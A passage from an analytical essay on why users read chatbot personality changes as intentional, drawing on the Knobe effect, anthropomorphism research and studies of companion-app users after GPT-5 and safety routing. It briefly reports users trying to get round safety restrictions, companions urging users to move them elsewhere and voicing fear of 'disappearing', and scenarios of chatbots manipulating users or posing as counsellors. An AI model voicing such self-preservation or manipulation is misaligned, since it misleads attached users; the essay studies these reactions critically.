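| Lieutenant | Takes soldiers out of the line of fire | 30% |

The chairman has the same knowledge and indifference in both stories, which differ only in whether the side effect is harmful or helpful. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants in the two experiments gave an average of 4.8 for blame in the harmful cases and 1.4 for praise in the helpful ones. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). Knobe suggested that people may see harmful side effects as intentional more often than helpful ones because they give more blame for harm than praise for help.

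The harmful cases also do not fit the conditions listed in 1997, since the chairman has no desire to harm anything. Attribution theorists can describe such cases by separating intention from foreknowledge. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models' judgements of blame, applies "intention" to an action and "foreknowledge" to its outcome. By these definitions, the chairman intends the programme and foresees the harm, a distinction most of Knobe's participants did not make.

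A chatbot company can easily end up in the chairman's position. Suppose a product manager reports that new training will reduce factual errors but make the chatbot colder, and the head of the company answers that only accuracy matters. If Knobe's result applies, users who dislike the coldness will mostly say the company made the chatbot cold on purpose. If the same training had made it pleasantly warmer, most would call the warmth a by-product. Anthropic's decision in March 2026 to trade a little of Claude Code's intelligence for speed had the same structure. Programmers who cared about the lost intelligence would tend to call the loss deliberate, while those who mainly wanted shorter waits would not.

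The same change can be bad for one user and good for another, which affects the feedback a company hears. Assume, for illustration, that Knobe's percentages carry over exactly and that 40% of users dislike the colder tone while the rest welcome it. About 47% of users (0.4 × 82% + 0.6 × 23%) would then call the coldness deliberate. On a forum where 90% of those posting dislike it, the figure would be 76%. People posting there would be far more likely than users as a whole to see a plan, although everyone had the same information.

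Unlike most companies, the chairman says outright that he doesn't care. Users might judge a company less harshly if it regretted the colder tone and warned them about it. The prediction also depends on the company foreseeing the harm, or at least on users believing that it did. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compared blame for individuals, groups and robots, and found that whether the agent knew of the harm mattered much more than what kind of agent it was. Users who think a company must have known what its update would do may therefore judge it as they would the chairman, even if it didn't know.

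### Disputes over the chairman

Few people dispute the pattern in Knobe's answers. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the early research, lists replications across different stories, cultures and age groups. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports more recent human ratings by Zucchelli and colleagues, which averaged 7.62 for the intentionality of bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones. The paper also found the asymmetry in language models after fine-tuning, but hardly any before it. A user who asks the chatbot itself whether its maker turned it cold on purpose may therefore get an answer with the same bias.

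Researchers disagree about why people answer this way, and their explanations have different implications for chatbots. Knobe argues that moral judgement affects how people apply the concept of intentional action. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises a broader account by Uttich and Lombrozo, in which the effect depends on whether the agent breaks a norm, moral or otherwise. If they are right, the effect is more likely to extend to changes in a chatbot's tone. Hardly anyone thinks brevity is immoral, but regular users may well think a chatbot ought to keep its familiar manner.

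*The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (Machery, 2008) proposes that people see the harm as a cost the chairman incurs to make his profit, and that they think of costs as incurred intentionally. Someone who pays an extra dollar for a drink does so intentionally, even if he would rather keep the dollar. This account doesn't require wrongdoing. It fits a company that accepts a colder tone in exchange for accuracy particularly well, and it implies that explaining the trade-off openly could strengthen the impression of intent.

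Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suspect that the answers reflect how people talk. Saying that the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him, so people who want to blame him say the harm was intentional. In a reply, Knobe notes that they accept the finding about ordinary language but question what it reveals about the underlying concept. If Adams and Steadman are right, some users who write "they made it cold on purpose" are mainly expressing anger and would describe the company's plans more cautiously if asked directly.

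Whether people call a change deliberate may depend on how the question is worded. Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, point out that people seem to judge whether someone *had an intention* by that person's state of mind, but to let how good or bad the behaviour is influence whether they say the person *acted intentionally*. Fewer people might therefore say yes to "Did the company intend to make the chatbot colder?" than to "Did the company make it colder intentionally?"

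### When the machine seems to have a mind

A company is made up of people, who have intentions, but to suspect the model itself, a user must first credit software with something like a mind. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out a theory of when people do this, with three factors that can each make it more or less likely.

One factor is how readily a thing reminds people of what they know about humans. A face or a voice can do this, and a chatbot that writes "I" and asks about someone's day probably does it better than most gadgets. Another is the desire for company. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes a study in which lonelier people were more likely to attribute human traits to objects such as Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its owner. The third factor, "effectance motivation", is people's desire to understand, predict and control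 what happens around them. They know minds better than any other mechanism, so when they need an explanation, they assume a mind is at work.

An unexpected change in personality should act mainly on effectance, the motivation to understand, predict and control how something behaves. People already feel this motivation strongly towards chatbots. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants rated it at 5.61 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.90 for their enjoyment of casual chat with a chatbot.

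The main experimental support comes from five studies that Waytz and colleagues published in 2010. In one, people who reported more computer malfunctions also saw more of a mind in their computers. This is weak evidence by itself, since people who already see a mind in their computer may remember its failures better. But in three further studies, people evaluated gadgets and robots that behaved either predictably or unpredictably, and each time they attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. In brain scans, the unpredictable ones also prompted more activity in regions that people use to think about other minds.

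The fifth study tested the motivation separately from the strange behaviour. Everyone watched videos of the same robot, but the participants who could earn money by predicting what it would do anthropomorphized it more. Waytz's chapter, the researcher's own summary of this work, reports these differences without giving their sizes.

It also describes an experiment by Barrett and Johnson in which an electromagnet moved marbles. People who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while people without control did so significantly more often. Control may similarly affect how users read a change in a chatbot's tone. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants used sliders to change a chatbot's personality, and many described the result as their own choice. One wrote that the chatbot behaved "according to the different personalities that I had chosen". This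 is a rare study of a chatbot whose personality really did change, but it had no group that experienced the same changes without control, and a quarter of its participants noticed little difference.

The studies of erratic gadgets apply only partly to a chatbot whose personality has changed. A chatbot that has become consistently curt is predictable again, so any effect of unpredictability should be strongest just after the change, or when a router keeps switching the tone back and forth. The studies also measured how much mind people saw in a device, not whether they thought it had done a particular thing on purpose. Nor do the studies explain suspicion of the company, which doesn't require anthropomorphism.

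Crediting a thing with a mind seems to satisfy the need for an explanation. When Waytz and colleagues told participants to write about a puppy, an alarm clock, a robot and some moving shapes, participants felt they understood and could predict the ones they had described in human terms better than those they had described objectively. Waytz warns that this may be only an illusion of control. Some evidence suggests that it also changes expectations, since people who read about the stock market in human terms are more inclined to think a trend will continue. A user who decides the chatbot has turned against her may likewise expect it to stay cold, while someone who suspects a bug can expect it to be fixed.

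### Mind attribution to language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which a majority of a representative US sample attributed at least some conscious experience and other mental states to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. Frequent use may encourage this belief or result from it, but either way the people most likely to notice a change of tone are also more likely to see a mind behind it.

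How others describe chatbots can shift these beliefs. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly than the other groups that models have mental capacities, including intentions. A second study with 604 people replicated the result. People must believe a model can have intentions before they can suspect it of turning cold on purpose, so users of apps advertised as companions may be more likely to suspect this.

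However, a chatbot can seem more humanlike without seeming more likely to have a mind. In an experiment with roughly 2,400 participants, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that people rated the most humanlike version of a chatbot 0.39 points more "humanlike" than the least humanlike version, but their ratings of its consciousness did not change significantly. A chatty manner alone may therefore do little to persuade people that a chatbot has a mind that could hold a grudge.

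A chatbot that unexpectedly turns cold could seem either more or less human. The gadget studies suggest that unexpected behaviour makes a machine seem more human, but a loss of warmth may have the opposite effect. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,000 conversations between 115 people and chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. All three qualities influenced how people perceived the chatbots, so one that loses its warmth should seem less human. People also found the chatbots more human-like and felt more connected to them when discussing personal topics, such as relationship advice, than factual ones. Perhaps users see more mind in a chatbot for a few days after it changes, while they are trying to explain the change, and less once they are used to it. Testing this would require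 following the same users through a change.

Of the studies here, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) came closest to that. For a month, 22 adults chatted with "Day", a companion the researchers had built with hidden conversational goals. Sometimes Day kept asking for more about a subject. At other times it said it was getting bored and wanted to switch topics. Participants perceived these switches as Day deliberately taking over the conversation, and one concluded that "It has a mind of its own."

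Afterwards the researchers showed participants the instructions behind Day's behaviour. Some felt empowered and others disenchanted. Participants had been right to sense a purpose, but it belonged to the researchers, whose instructions Day was following. The study was small, and a sudden change of subject differs from a lasting change of personality. Day also explained its behaviour by claiming to be bored, whereas users of a chatbot that has only become curt have to guess at a motive themselves.

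## Whom users hold responsible: the model, the company or both

People who chatted with Day, the companion with hidden goals, attributed its changes of topic to Day itself, although researchers had written its instructions. When a commercial chatbot turns cold, its users have more possible sources to consider: the company, the model, the two as a single thing, or themselves. Where they place the source is called the "locus of change". A user can trace a change to the company without accusing it of anything, because they may think the change was an accident.

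Most of the evidence comes from people whose companion chatbots actually changed or disappeared. Nearly all of them were attached to their chatbots, and many chose to write about the loss in public, so their reactions are a poor guide to those of people who use a chatbot for spreadsheets.

### The computer or the programmer

Researchers were asking whom people think they are dealing with long before computers could hold a conversation. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) review experiments in which people applied social rules to ordinary computers. People were polite to them, for instance, rating a computer's performance more kindly when they gave the rating on that computer than on a different one. Nass and Moon think people do this "mindlessly", out of habit, rather than because they believe the machine is human.

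But a polite user might also be thinking of whoever wrote the program. Dourish raised this possibility in a review of *The Media Equation*, a book about the same line of research. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested it in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. They gave every participant an identical session at a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people think of a programmer anyway, this label should make no difference. The two groups responded differently, however, and so did the groups in a second experiment that replaced the programmer with an imagined "networker". Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer itself.

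Participants in these experiments did not have to explain a change or blame anyone for it. Users may respond to the chatbot while chatting and think of the company only when something goes wrong. The experiments do show that what people are told about the source matters. A user who reads about an update first may therefore blame the company, while one who just gets a curt reply may blame the chatbot.

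In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often users treat an assistant as having a mind, using language models to play both sides of 23,400 conversations. About 34% of the simulated users' messages treated the assistant as having a mind, though even a question like "What do you think?" counted. The results depended heavily on which model played the user. Making the simulated user anxious about attachment raised the rate by 2 percentage points with one model and by 24 with another. Yan and colleagues offer these results as hypotheses to test on people.

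### The companion and the platform

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how real users attribute responsibility for a change. The researchers collected posts from five Reddit forums, including those for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika and two for people in relationships with AI. The study covers anything that seriously disrupted a user's connection with a companion, including model updates, new content filters and the user's own decision to delete the app, so its subject is broader than personality change.

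The researchers removed deleted and empty posts, which left 307,717, and used a language model to pick out 86,551 that might describe such a disruption. They then read about 800 posts by hand, stopping when two rounds in a row produced no new ideas, and based their findings on those 800. The filter was loose, so 86,551 is a poor estimate of how many posts describe a loss. In a test on 500 posts, it flagged 68, and the researchers agreed with 41 of those. It missed another nine. It also flagged 28% of the full collection, twice the rate in the test.

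Many users wrote about the companion and the platform as separate parties. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call this the "user-companion-infrastructure triangle", where the infrastructure is the model and the service that runs it. "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," one user wrote, referring to another companion app. Others saved chat logs and character descriptions to carry a companion's "essence" to a new service. Some also distinguished their companion from the standard model that produced its words, and took a bland, generic reply to mean that the standard model had interrupted.

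If the persona account of chatbots is right, the character a user knows is distinct from the network that produces its replies, and a good description with some old chats may get another network to play a similar character. But the character doesn't continue to exist somewhere while a different model answers. Routing comes closest to that, because when a router sends one message to a stricter model, the usual model is still available and may answer the next. After a full replacement, such as GPT-5 for GPT-4o, there is no old companion behind the new replies trying to speak.

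### Four places to put the change

Users who blamed the platform tended to believe that their companion was intact but held back. One wrote that a Claude upgrade had "possessed" a companion so that she could no longer speak as herself. Others described companions as "trapped behind the Safety Layer". These users asked for help, looked for ways around restrictions and treated safeguards as obstacles between them and the real companion. One user kept feeding archived conversations back into the chatbot, despite knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction.

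Some users blamed the platform even when the chatbot itself ended the relationship. After receiving breakup messages from their companion, they concluded that the platform had forced the breakup.

Other users thought the companion itself had become someone different. They tended to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over, since they no longer believed there was anyone to rescue. Some thought only that its character had changed, while others attributed intent to the model, believing it had decided to leave. Poonsiriwong and colleagues looked for people who saw a change as the companion's own doing and still hoped to reverse it, but rarely found any. Their explanation is that users who believe a companion has a will of its own also respect its choices. It may also matter that users can respond to a platform's actions by rewriting instructions or moving to a competitor, but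 have no similar remedy against a companion's decision.

A small minority did not separate the companion from the platform. One of them, who had "an entire AI family" in GPT-4o, had realised that the GPT-5 versions would inherit the memories but would not be the same beings, because each model "is literally a different neural network". These users saw a new model as a new companion, and they too tended to accept the loss.

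Finally, some users ended the relationship themselves. Leaving could hurt a great deal, but they knew who had ended it and why. These users appeared less often in the posts, asked for less help and were more likely to move on. One set strict rules, including no last message and no replacement character. Another had come to understand through the companion that they were transgender, and left to live that life outside the chat.

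Users' reactions also depended on how human the companion seemed. Those who gave it a name and a gender described heartbreak, while those who treated it as a tool complained about the service and rarely called the loss permanent. One of them asked, "Is this just happening to me or is everyone else having this problem too?" This is a sensible question to ask about a product, and it is the first question in Kelley's covariation model.

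### What forum posts can and cannot show

Posts like these are good evidence of what some people believe and how they connect one belief to another. The writers posted without being prompted, often within days of the events they described. They also raised questions an experimenter might never have thought to ask, such as whether a companion was trapped.

The posts can't show how common each belief is. The researchers don't count how many users held the model, the company or both responsible, and a count would mean little because they deliberately sought unusual cases. Users who weren't bothered by a change mostly never posted. Newcomers to a forum may also pick up the word "lobotomized" from other posts, along with the theory behind it. Even the users' vocabulary is hard to interpret. Some who wrote of a companion's death meant that it was gone for good, but one reported having managed to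 "partially 'reincarnate' her on Gemini".

The link between blaming the platform and trying to get the old companion back is harder to assess, because it can appear in forum posts even if it doesn't exist among users overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users blame the platform and another 1,000 think the companion itself has changed. In each group, 500 try to get the old companion back and 500 accept the loss, so blame and response are unrelated. Users who blame the platform and want the old companion back have a good reason to post, because other users may know a workaround. Suppose 12% of them post, compared with 3% of those who blame the platform but accept the loss. In the other group, 3% of those still trying post, and 6% of those who accept the loss write a farewell. The forum then contains 75 posts blaming the platform, of which 60 (80%) are about getting the old companion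 back, and 45 posts about a changed companion, of which 15 (33%) are.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that posts about platform changes were often requests for help, while posts about breakups started by the companion mostly looked back on what had happened. They observed each user at only one moment, so they can't tell whether users assign blame before they respond. A user who can't bear to lose a companion may blame the company because that lets them believe the companion still exists. I would therefore treat the link between whom users blame and how they respond as a plausible hypothesis with many good illustrations.

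### ChatGPT companions after GPT-5

Interviews and surveys can reach people who wouldn't have posted. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) combined 13 interviews and 43 survey responses with 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum about romantic AI companions. They still recruited participants mainly through companion communities, and through TikTok.

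Here too, all but one of the people interviewed distinguished their companion from the platform, which they saw as a channel for it. The exception regarded Claude itself as the companion. Participants generally described model changes as outside forces acting on the companion. In the survey, one respondent called a companion "censored", and another complained of a refusal "to let him speak".

Part of the survey suggests why users so rarely blame the companion. Twenty-eight respondents answered questions about its mind, and they believed more strongly that others could wrong the companion than that it could wrong anyone. Someone who believes this will more easily see a cold companion as a victim than as a culprit. Lee and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, and the sample is tiny.

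Participants also seem to have taken it as a sign of agency when a companion chose its own name, confessed its feelings or called the user out, but they tended to blame the company when it refused a request or turned distant. This resembles Morewedge's finding that people suspect an outside agent more readily after a loss than after a win, although nobody has tested whether this holds for chatbots that change. There were exceptions, such as a participant who attributed odd behaviour to glitches and excused it "because he's a digital entity".

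The chatbots' replies may have strengthened users' belief that their companion was captive. Many participants reported that their companion had encouraged them to move it to another platform, and one companion's messages expressed fear of "disappearing". A language model can easily produce such lines when it continues a love story in which the couple is under threat, but users may read them as the companion's own account of being harmed.

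The survey also asked how much various parties influenced or controlled the relationship. Respondents rated themselves highest, then the companion, then the company. The difference between companion and company was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The test statistic, U = 1,128 out of a possible 1,849, means that a randomly chosen rating of the companion would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the company about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. With only 43 respondents, this result is too uncertain to show either a real difference or equal influence. The test also loses information by treating the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people. The question was about influence on the relationship as a whole, so a respondent could rate the companion highly and still blame the company for every bad update.

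Lee and colleagues compared trends on the forum before and after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. They scored each day's posts with a dictionary that rates words for valence (how pleasant they are) and dominance (how much control they suggest). Neither changed much immediately after the release, but their trends reversed. Valence had been rising by 0.00017 a day and then fell by 0.00033 a day, while dominance went from a slight rise to a slight fall. The share of discussion about model changes jumped at the release, then grew by about 0.09 percentage points a day, or nearly three points a month.

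The forum became gloomier and more preoccupied with updates, but it is unclear whether GPT-5 alone was responsible, because OpenAI began routing some sensitive conversations to other models that autumn. The sampling could also have affected the trend. The researchers took the forum's highest-scoring and newest posts, then added others by the same users. Because the newest posts all come from the end of the period, the earlier months may contain a larger share of popular, cheerful posts. The fall in valence shows that people were unhappy, but not whom they blamed. The topics of the threads give a better hint. People complained much more about what the system did than about the company's policies and leadership. Of 283 threads about model changes and limits, 89 were mainly about refusals and guardrails, 60 about automatic rerouting, and 34 about OpenAI's policies and its chief executive, Sam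 Altman.

### When the app shuts down

The developer of Soulmate, a companion app, closed it in 2023, so its users knew who had ended the service. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described a complex loss and called it a metaphorical or literal death. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* quotes one of them, Mike, as saying of his lost companion Anne, "I hope she can come back."

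Banks also found that users often prepared for the end together with their companions, and most coped by saving the companion's persona to recreate it elsewhere. They treated the companion as a partner in a crisis that someone else had caused. This fits the triangle well, but it complicates the idea that people stop trying once a loss is final. The app was gone, but many users evidently didn't think the companion had to go with it. A personality change is more ambiguous than a shutdown, because the app still works and something still responds under the old name.

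### Blame without attachment

People judging a stranger's conversation have no companion to protect, and they divide responsibility differently. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about manipulative or deceptive chatbot behaviour. Each participant read 11 short scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same message, and discussed who was responsible for any manipulation.

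Whom participants blamed depended on what the chatbot had done. When it posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it supplied academic references that it had probably made up, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. In a scenario about exaggerated praise, 6 blamed the user, one of them on the grounds that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

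A plausible reason for the difference is that a fake licence looks like something a company designed or at least allowed, while invented references look like a familiar weakness of language models. Participants who blamed the company often mentioned design and benefit to the business, while those who blamed the model mentioned bias or its "nature to respond to input". Shi and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on misleading websites, where users overwhelmingly blamed the company. Unlike a deceptive button, which someone has to place on the page, the individual sentence that misleads an AI model's user isn't written by anyone at the company.

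Users who take a sudden loss of warmth for a new policy would blame the company, and those who take it for a quirk of the technology would blame the model. The interviews didn't test this, since none of the scenarios involved a chatbot that had changed. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and when participants saw nothing manipulative, the interviewer defined the behaviour in question, which may have made some of them more willing to assign blame.

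One participant held both the model and the company responsible, but thought the company's disclaimer put it in "a grey area". Two people blamed nobody for the fake counsellor, and another participant suspected that one odd reply was just a technical issue.

Participants also disagreed about what the chatbot was doing. Some thought it was trying to persuade them, and others insisted it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that it had no inner life but still described its replies as if it cared or felt disappointed. Someone in that group might tell an interviewer that the company is responsible and still be curt with the chatbot later.

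## Which motives users infer

When the young adults interviewed by Shi and colleagues blamed a company for a manipulative reply, they often mentioned what the company stood to gain. Users of chatbots that have actually changed do the same. In public complaints since 2025, they have attributed five main motives to companies: saving computing costs, increasing use, controlling users, avoiding lawsuits and protecting people. Nearly all of these complaints come from ChatGPT users. The theory that best explains their suspicion comes from research on advertising and selling, so applying it to chatbots is an extrapolation.

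No survey appears to have measured how common each inference is. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, classified tens of thousands of posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o by the posters' reasons and demands, but not by the motives they attributed to OpenAI. Rahimzadeh and colleagues counted complaints, but not the motives users inferred. Public posts can't establish these frequencies either, for the same reasons they can't show how many users blame the model or the company.

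### When a friendly question becomes a tactic

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people cope with attempts to influence them. Through years of advertisements and sales talk, people acquire "persuasion knowledge", which *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines as familiarity with common marketing tactics, plus assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. People combine this with what they know about the subject and about the "agent", meaning whoever they believe is behind the attempt.

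Once people recognise something as a tactic, its meaning changes for them. Suppose a woman who talks to a chatbot every evening reads that its maker tracks how many users return each day. That night the chatbot asks how her day went, as it always does. The question used to seem friendly, but now it seems designed to keep her talking.

The same knowledge can also make her suspicious of the opposite change. If the chatbot turns brief and cool a month later, she may remember that computing is expensive and conclude that the company is cutting costs. Either inference is reasonable on its own. But if she would take warmth as proof of manipulation and coolness as proof of stinginess, no change of tone could improve her opinion of the company, and she can learn little about its motives from tone alone.

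Persuasion knowledge consists of beliefs that can be wrong, and Friestad and Wright don't assume that people always use it to resist persuasion. A customer may recognize a sales tactic and still want the product. Friestad and Wright's model also fits warmth better than coolness, since a curt reply isn't obviously an attempt to persuade.

The textbook chapter *Persuasion and attitude change* summarises later work by Campbell and Kirmani, who found that people suspect a motive more readily when it comes to mind easily and they have mental capacity to spare. Someone absorbed in a conversation may therefore notice nothing, then become suspicious when rereading it after seeing a forum thread about cost-cutting. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* reports that people who focus on avoiding losses are more alert to manipulation than people who focus on gains, but only when the signs are ambiguous. When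 gain-focused people were prompted to be suspicious, they reacted like the loss-focused group. A thread full of accusations might likewise make contented users suspicious.

### Saving money and increasing use

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose among several models, some weaker and cheaper than others. According to Fortune (2025), some users suggested that OpenAI was deliberately deceiving them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who felt the router now sent all their questions to cheaper models. The columnist, who disclosed having a boyfriend at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, found the distrust reasonable because platforms will "push us to the cheapest option whenever they can".

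OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model. After the complaints, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ChatGPT would show which model was answering, and raised paying users' limit for the slower reasoning mode to 3,000 messages a week. The higher limit cost OpenAI money, but since it came after the protest, it is weak evidence of what the company had wanted before.

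Users who suspect cost-cutting have a sound basis, since routing easy questions to small models does save computation. But cost-cutting explains a worse answer better than a colder one. The computation a reply takes depends heavily on its length, but a cool paragraph takes about as much as a warm one. A user who complains that replies have become short therefore has better grounds for suspecting cost-cutting than one who complains only that they have become unfriendly.

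Cost came up again when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model. The campaign objected that this percentage was based on some 800 million people, most of whom had no access to GPT-4o. On those figures, 0.1% is 800,000 people. If, hypothetically, 40 million people had access, they would be 2% of that group. The campaign is right that the choice of denominator makes the share look smaller. But even 2% is a small group to keep a separate model running for, so the objection doesn't rule out cost as a motive.

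People usually suspect that a company makes its model warm to increase use. A forum user suspected this during the flattery episode of April 2025, and later reporting that OpenAI valued return visits gave the suspicion some support. The #keep4o campaign suspects the same motive behind Altman's promises. On 14 October 2025 he announced a version of ChatGPT that would behave more like GPT-4o and, as quoted by Kirgis and colleagues, would act like a friend "only if you want". According to the campaign, he said on 29 October that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o. The campaign calls these promises a trick to keep subscribers paying through the holidays.

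OpenAI does earn money from subscriptions, and it did retire the model on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The retirement shows that the plan Altman described in October did not last, but it doesn't show that he was lying then, because a company can change its plans in three months. A company that cared only about usage would have had a strong reason to keep a model that people loved enough to campaign for. Campaigners can answer that OpenAI wanted subscriptions in December and savings in February. That is possible, but their theory is hard to test if they can propose a different motive whenever the company changes direction.

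### Control, and a model that sounded condescending

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, it also took a choice away from users. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) likened the company to a "tyrant parent yanking the plate away" while insisting that it knew best what the child wanted. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Altman conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

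These users were right that the company had overridden their choice, but that doesn't show that it wanted control over them. A company can remove options simply to make a product easier to use. Platformer criticized the launch but saw good reasons to remove the menus where users pick a model. The quick reversal also suggests that OpenAI cared less about imposing GPT-5 on everyone than the comparison with a tyrant implies.

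GPT-5's tone may have made the charge of control seem more convincing. A week after the launch, Xiangyi Lin, a doctoral student in religious studies at Heidelberg University, published a short ethnography of the reaction on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025) describes users calling the new model "mechanical", "rigid" and "somewhat condescending". Some Chinese-speaking users explained this without inferring a motive. They speculated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on text from DeepSeek, a Chinese model that people often criticise for its patronising tone. Lin offers no evidence for this rumour.

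The day after the launch, Altman described the resistance as a wish for a "yes man" and warned against unhealthy reliance on AI. Lin argues that these comments, and later remarks about delusion, had the same condescension that users disliked in GPT-5, since they treated real feelings as symptoms for a company to manage. If users heard them that way, they could have inferred from the chief executive's public statements that the chatbot sounded condescending because the company looked down on them.

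Users didn't extend their suspicion to GPT-4o, which one praised for having "no personal agenda". Lin remarks that GPT-4o did come with subscription fees, but that users don't see their AI as the one demanding payment. This may help explain why users in these complaints attribute commercial motives to the company and hardly ever to the companion.

The ethnography is a blog article, and Lin doesn't say how many posts it draws on or how they were chosen. Lin also reports that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable. In another interview study, described in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a version of the work by Lee and colleagues, some people with AI companions welcomed the change too. One found GPT-5 "not overblown which is far better".

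*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, concludes that empathy did not change between them. If that is right, users who called the newer models cold may have been reacting to something else, perhaps greater caution.

### The dispute over safety routing

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) presented this as part of its work on recognising emotional distress, and gave "acute distress" as an example of what would trigger a switch. The blogger Manton Reece (2025) called it a good change but regretted that it had not come earlier.

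In late September, users discovered that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of their conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system. He said that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). But he spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder noted covers far more than acute distress.

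Users had no way to turn the safety routing off, and many subscribers were furious. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who wrote, "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance." BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

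Some users affected by the routing suspected no bad motive. In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber relayed the OpenAI support staff's explanation of the safety test but thought a bug was more likely. *Request for transparency + model choice after removal of GPT-4o* asked OpenAI to document how safety training affects tone, and made no accusation.

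A user called Lex tested the router at once and reported the results in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), which examined 48 exchanges and the technical data showing which model had answered. The usual model responded when Lex asked ChatGPT to "distil" its last reply, but the router sent the message to a safety model when Lex began the same request by calling the reply amazing and addressing the chatbot as "Nexus", the name Lex had given it. Lex concluded that OpenAI was policing affection and that "acute distress" was an excuse made up afterwards.

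The test is good evidence that harmless messages could trigger the router, but much weaker evidence of how often this happened, since it covers one user's conversations and its crucial comparison uses a single pair of messages. The dates also count against the claim that OpenAI made up an excuse afterwards, because it had published the "acute distress" explanation weeks before users found the router.

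A router built sincerely for safety would also switch many harmless messages, because acute distress is rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 messages come from people in acute distress, and that the detector catches 95 of these but wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998. The router then switches 2,093 messages, fewer than one in twenty of which come from someone in distress. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real error rates may be better or worse.) Almost everyone who complained of a needless switch would be right about their own case, but wrong to infer that the safety purpose was a pretense. Critics could still object that the system needlessly interrupts 21 people for every person in distress it detects.

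Those interruptions can hurt. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025 for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. One, who had filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI, felt stigmatised "just for having a feeling" when the tone changed, and said "it feels like a punishment". Another preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which didn't change the conversation's tone. Disclaimers are about the most obvious way for a company to protect itself legally, so this user can't have been objecting simply to the company protecting itself.

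The dispute continued after Altman acknowledged in October that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health. In November, the company invited questions on Reddit about its new, warmer GPT-5.1. The Decoder reports that the thread drew more than 1,200 comments, most sharply critical. Users described model switches after they vented about work or played out a fight in Dungeons & Dragons. The Decoder also points out that most ChatGPT users never look at the model settings.

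### Protection or liability?

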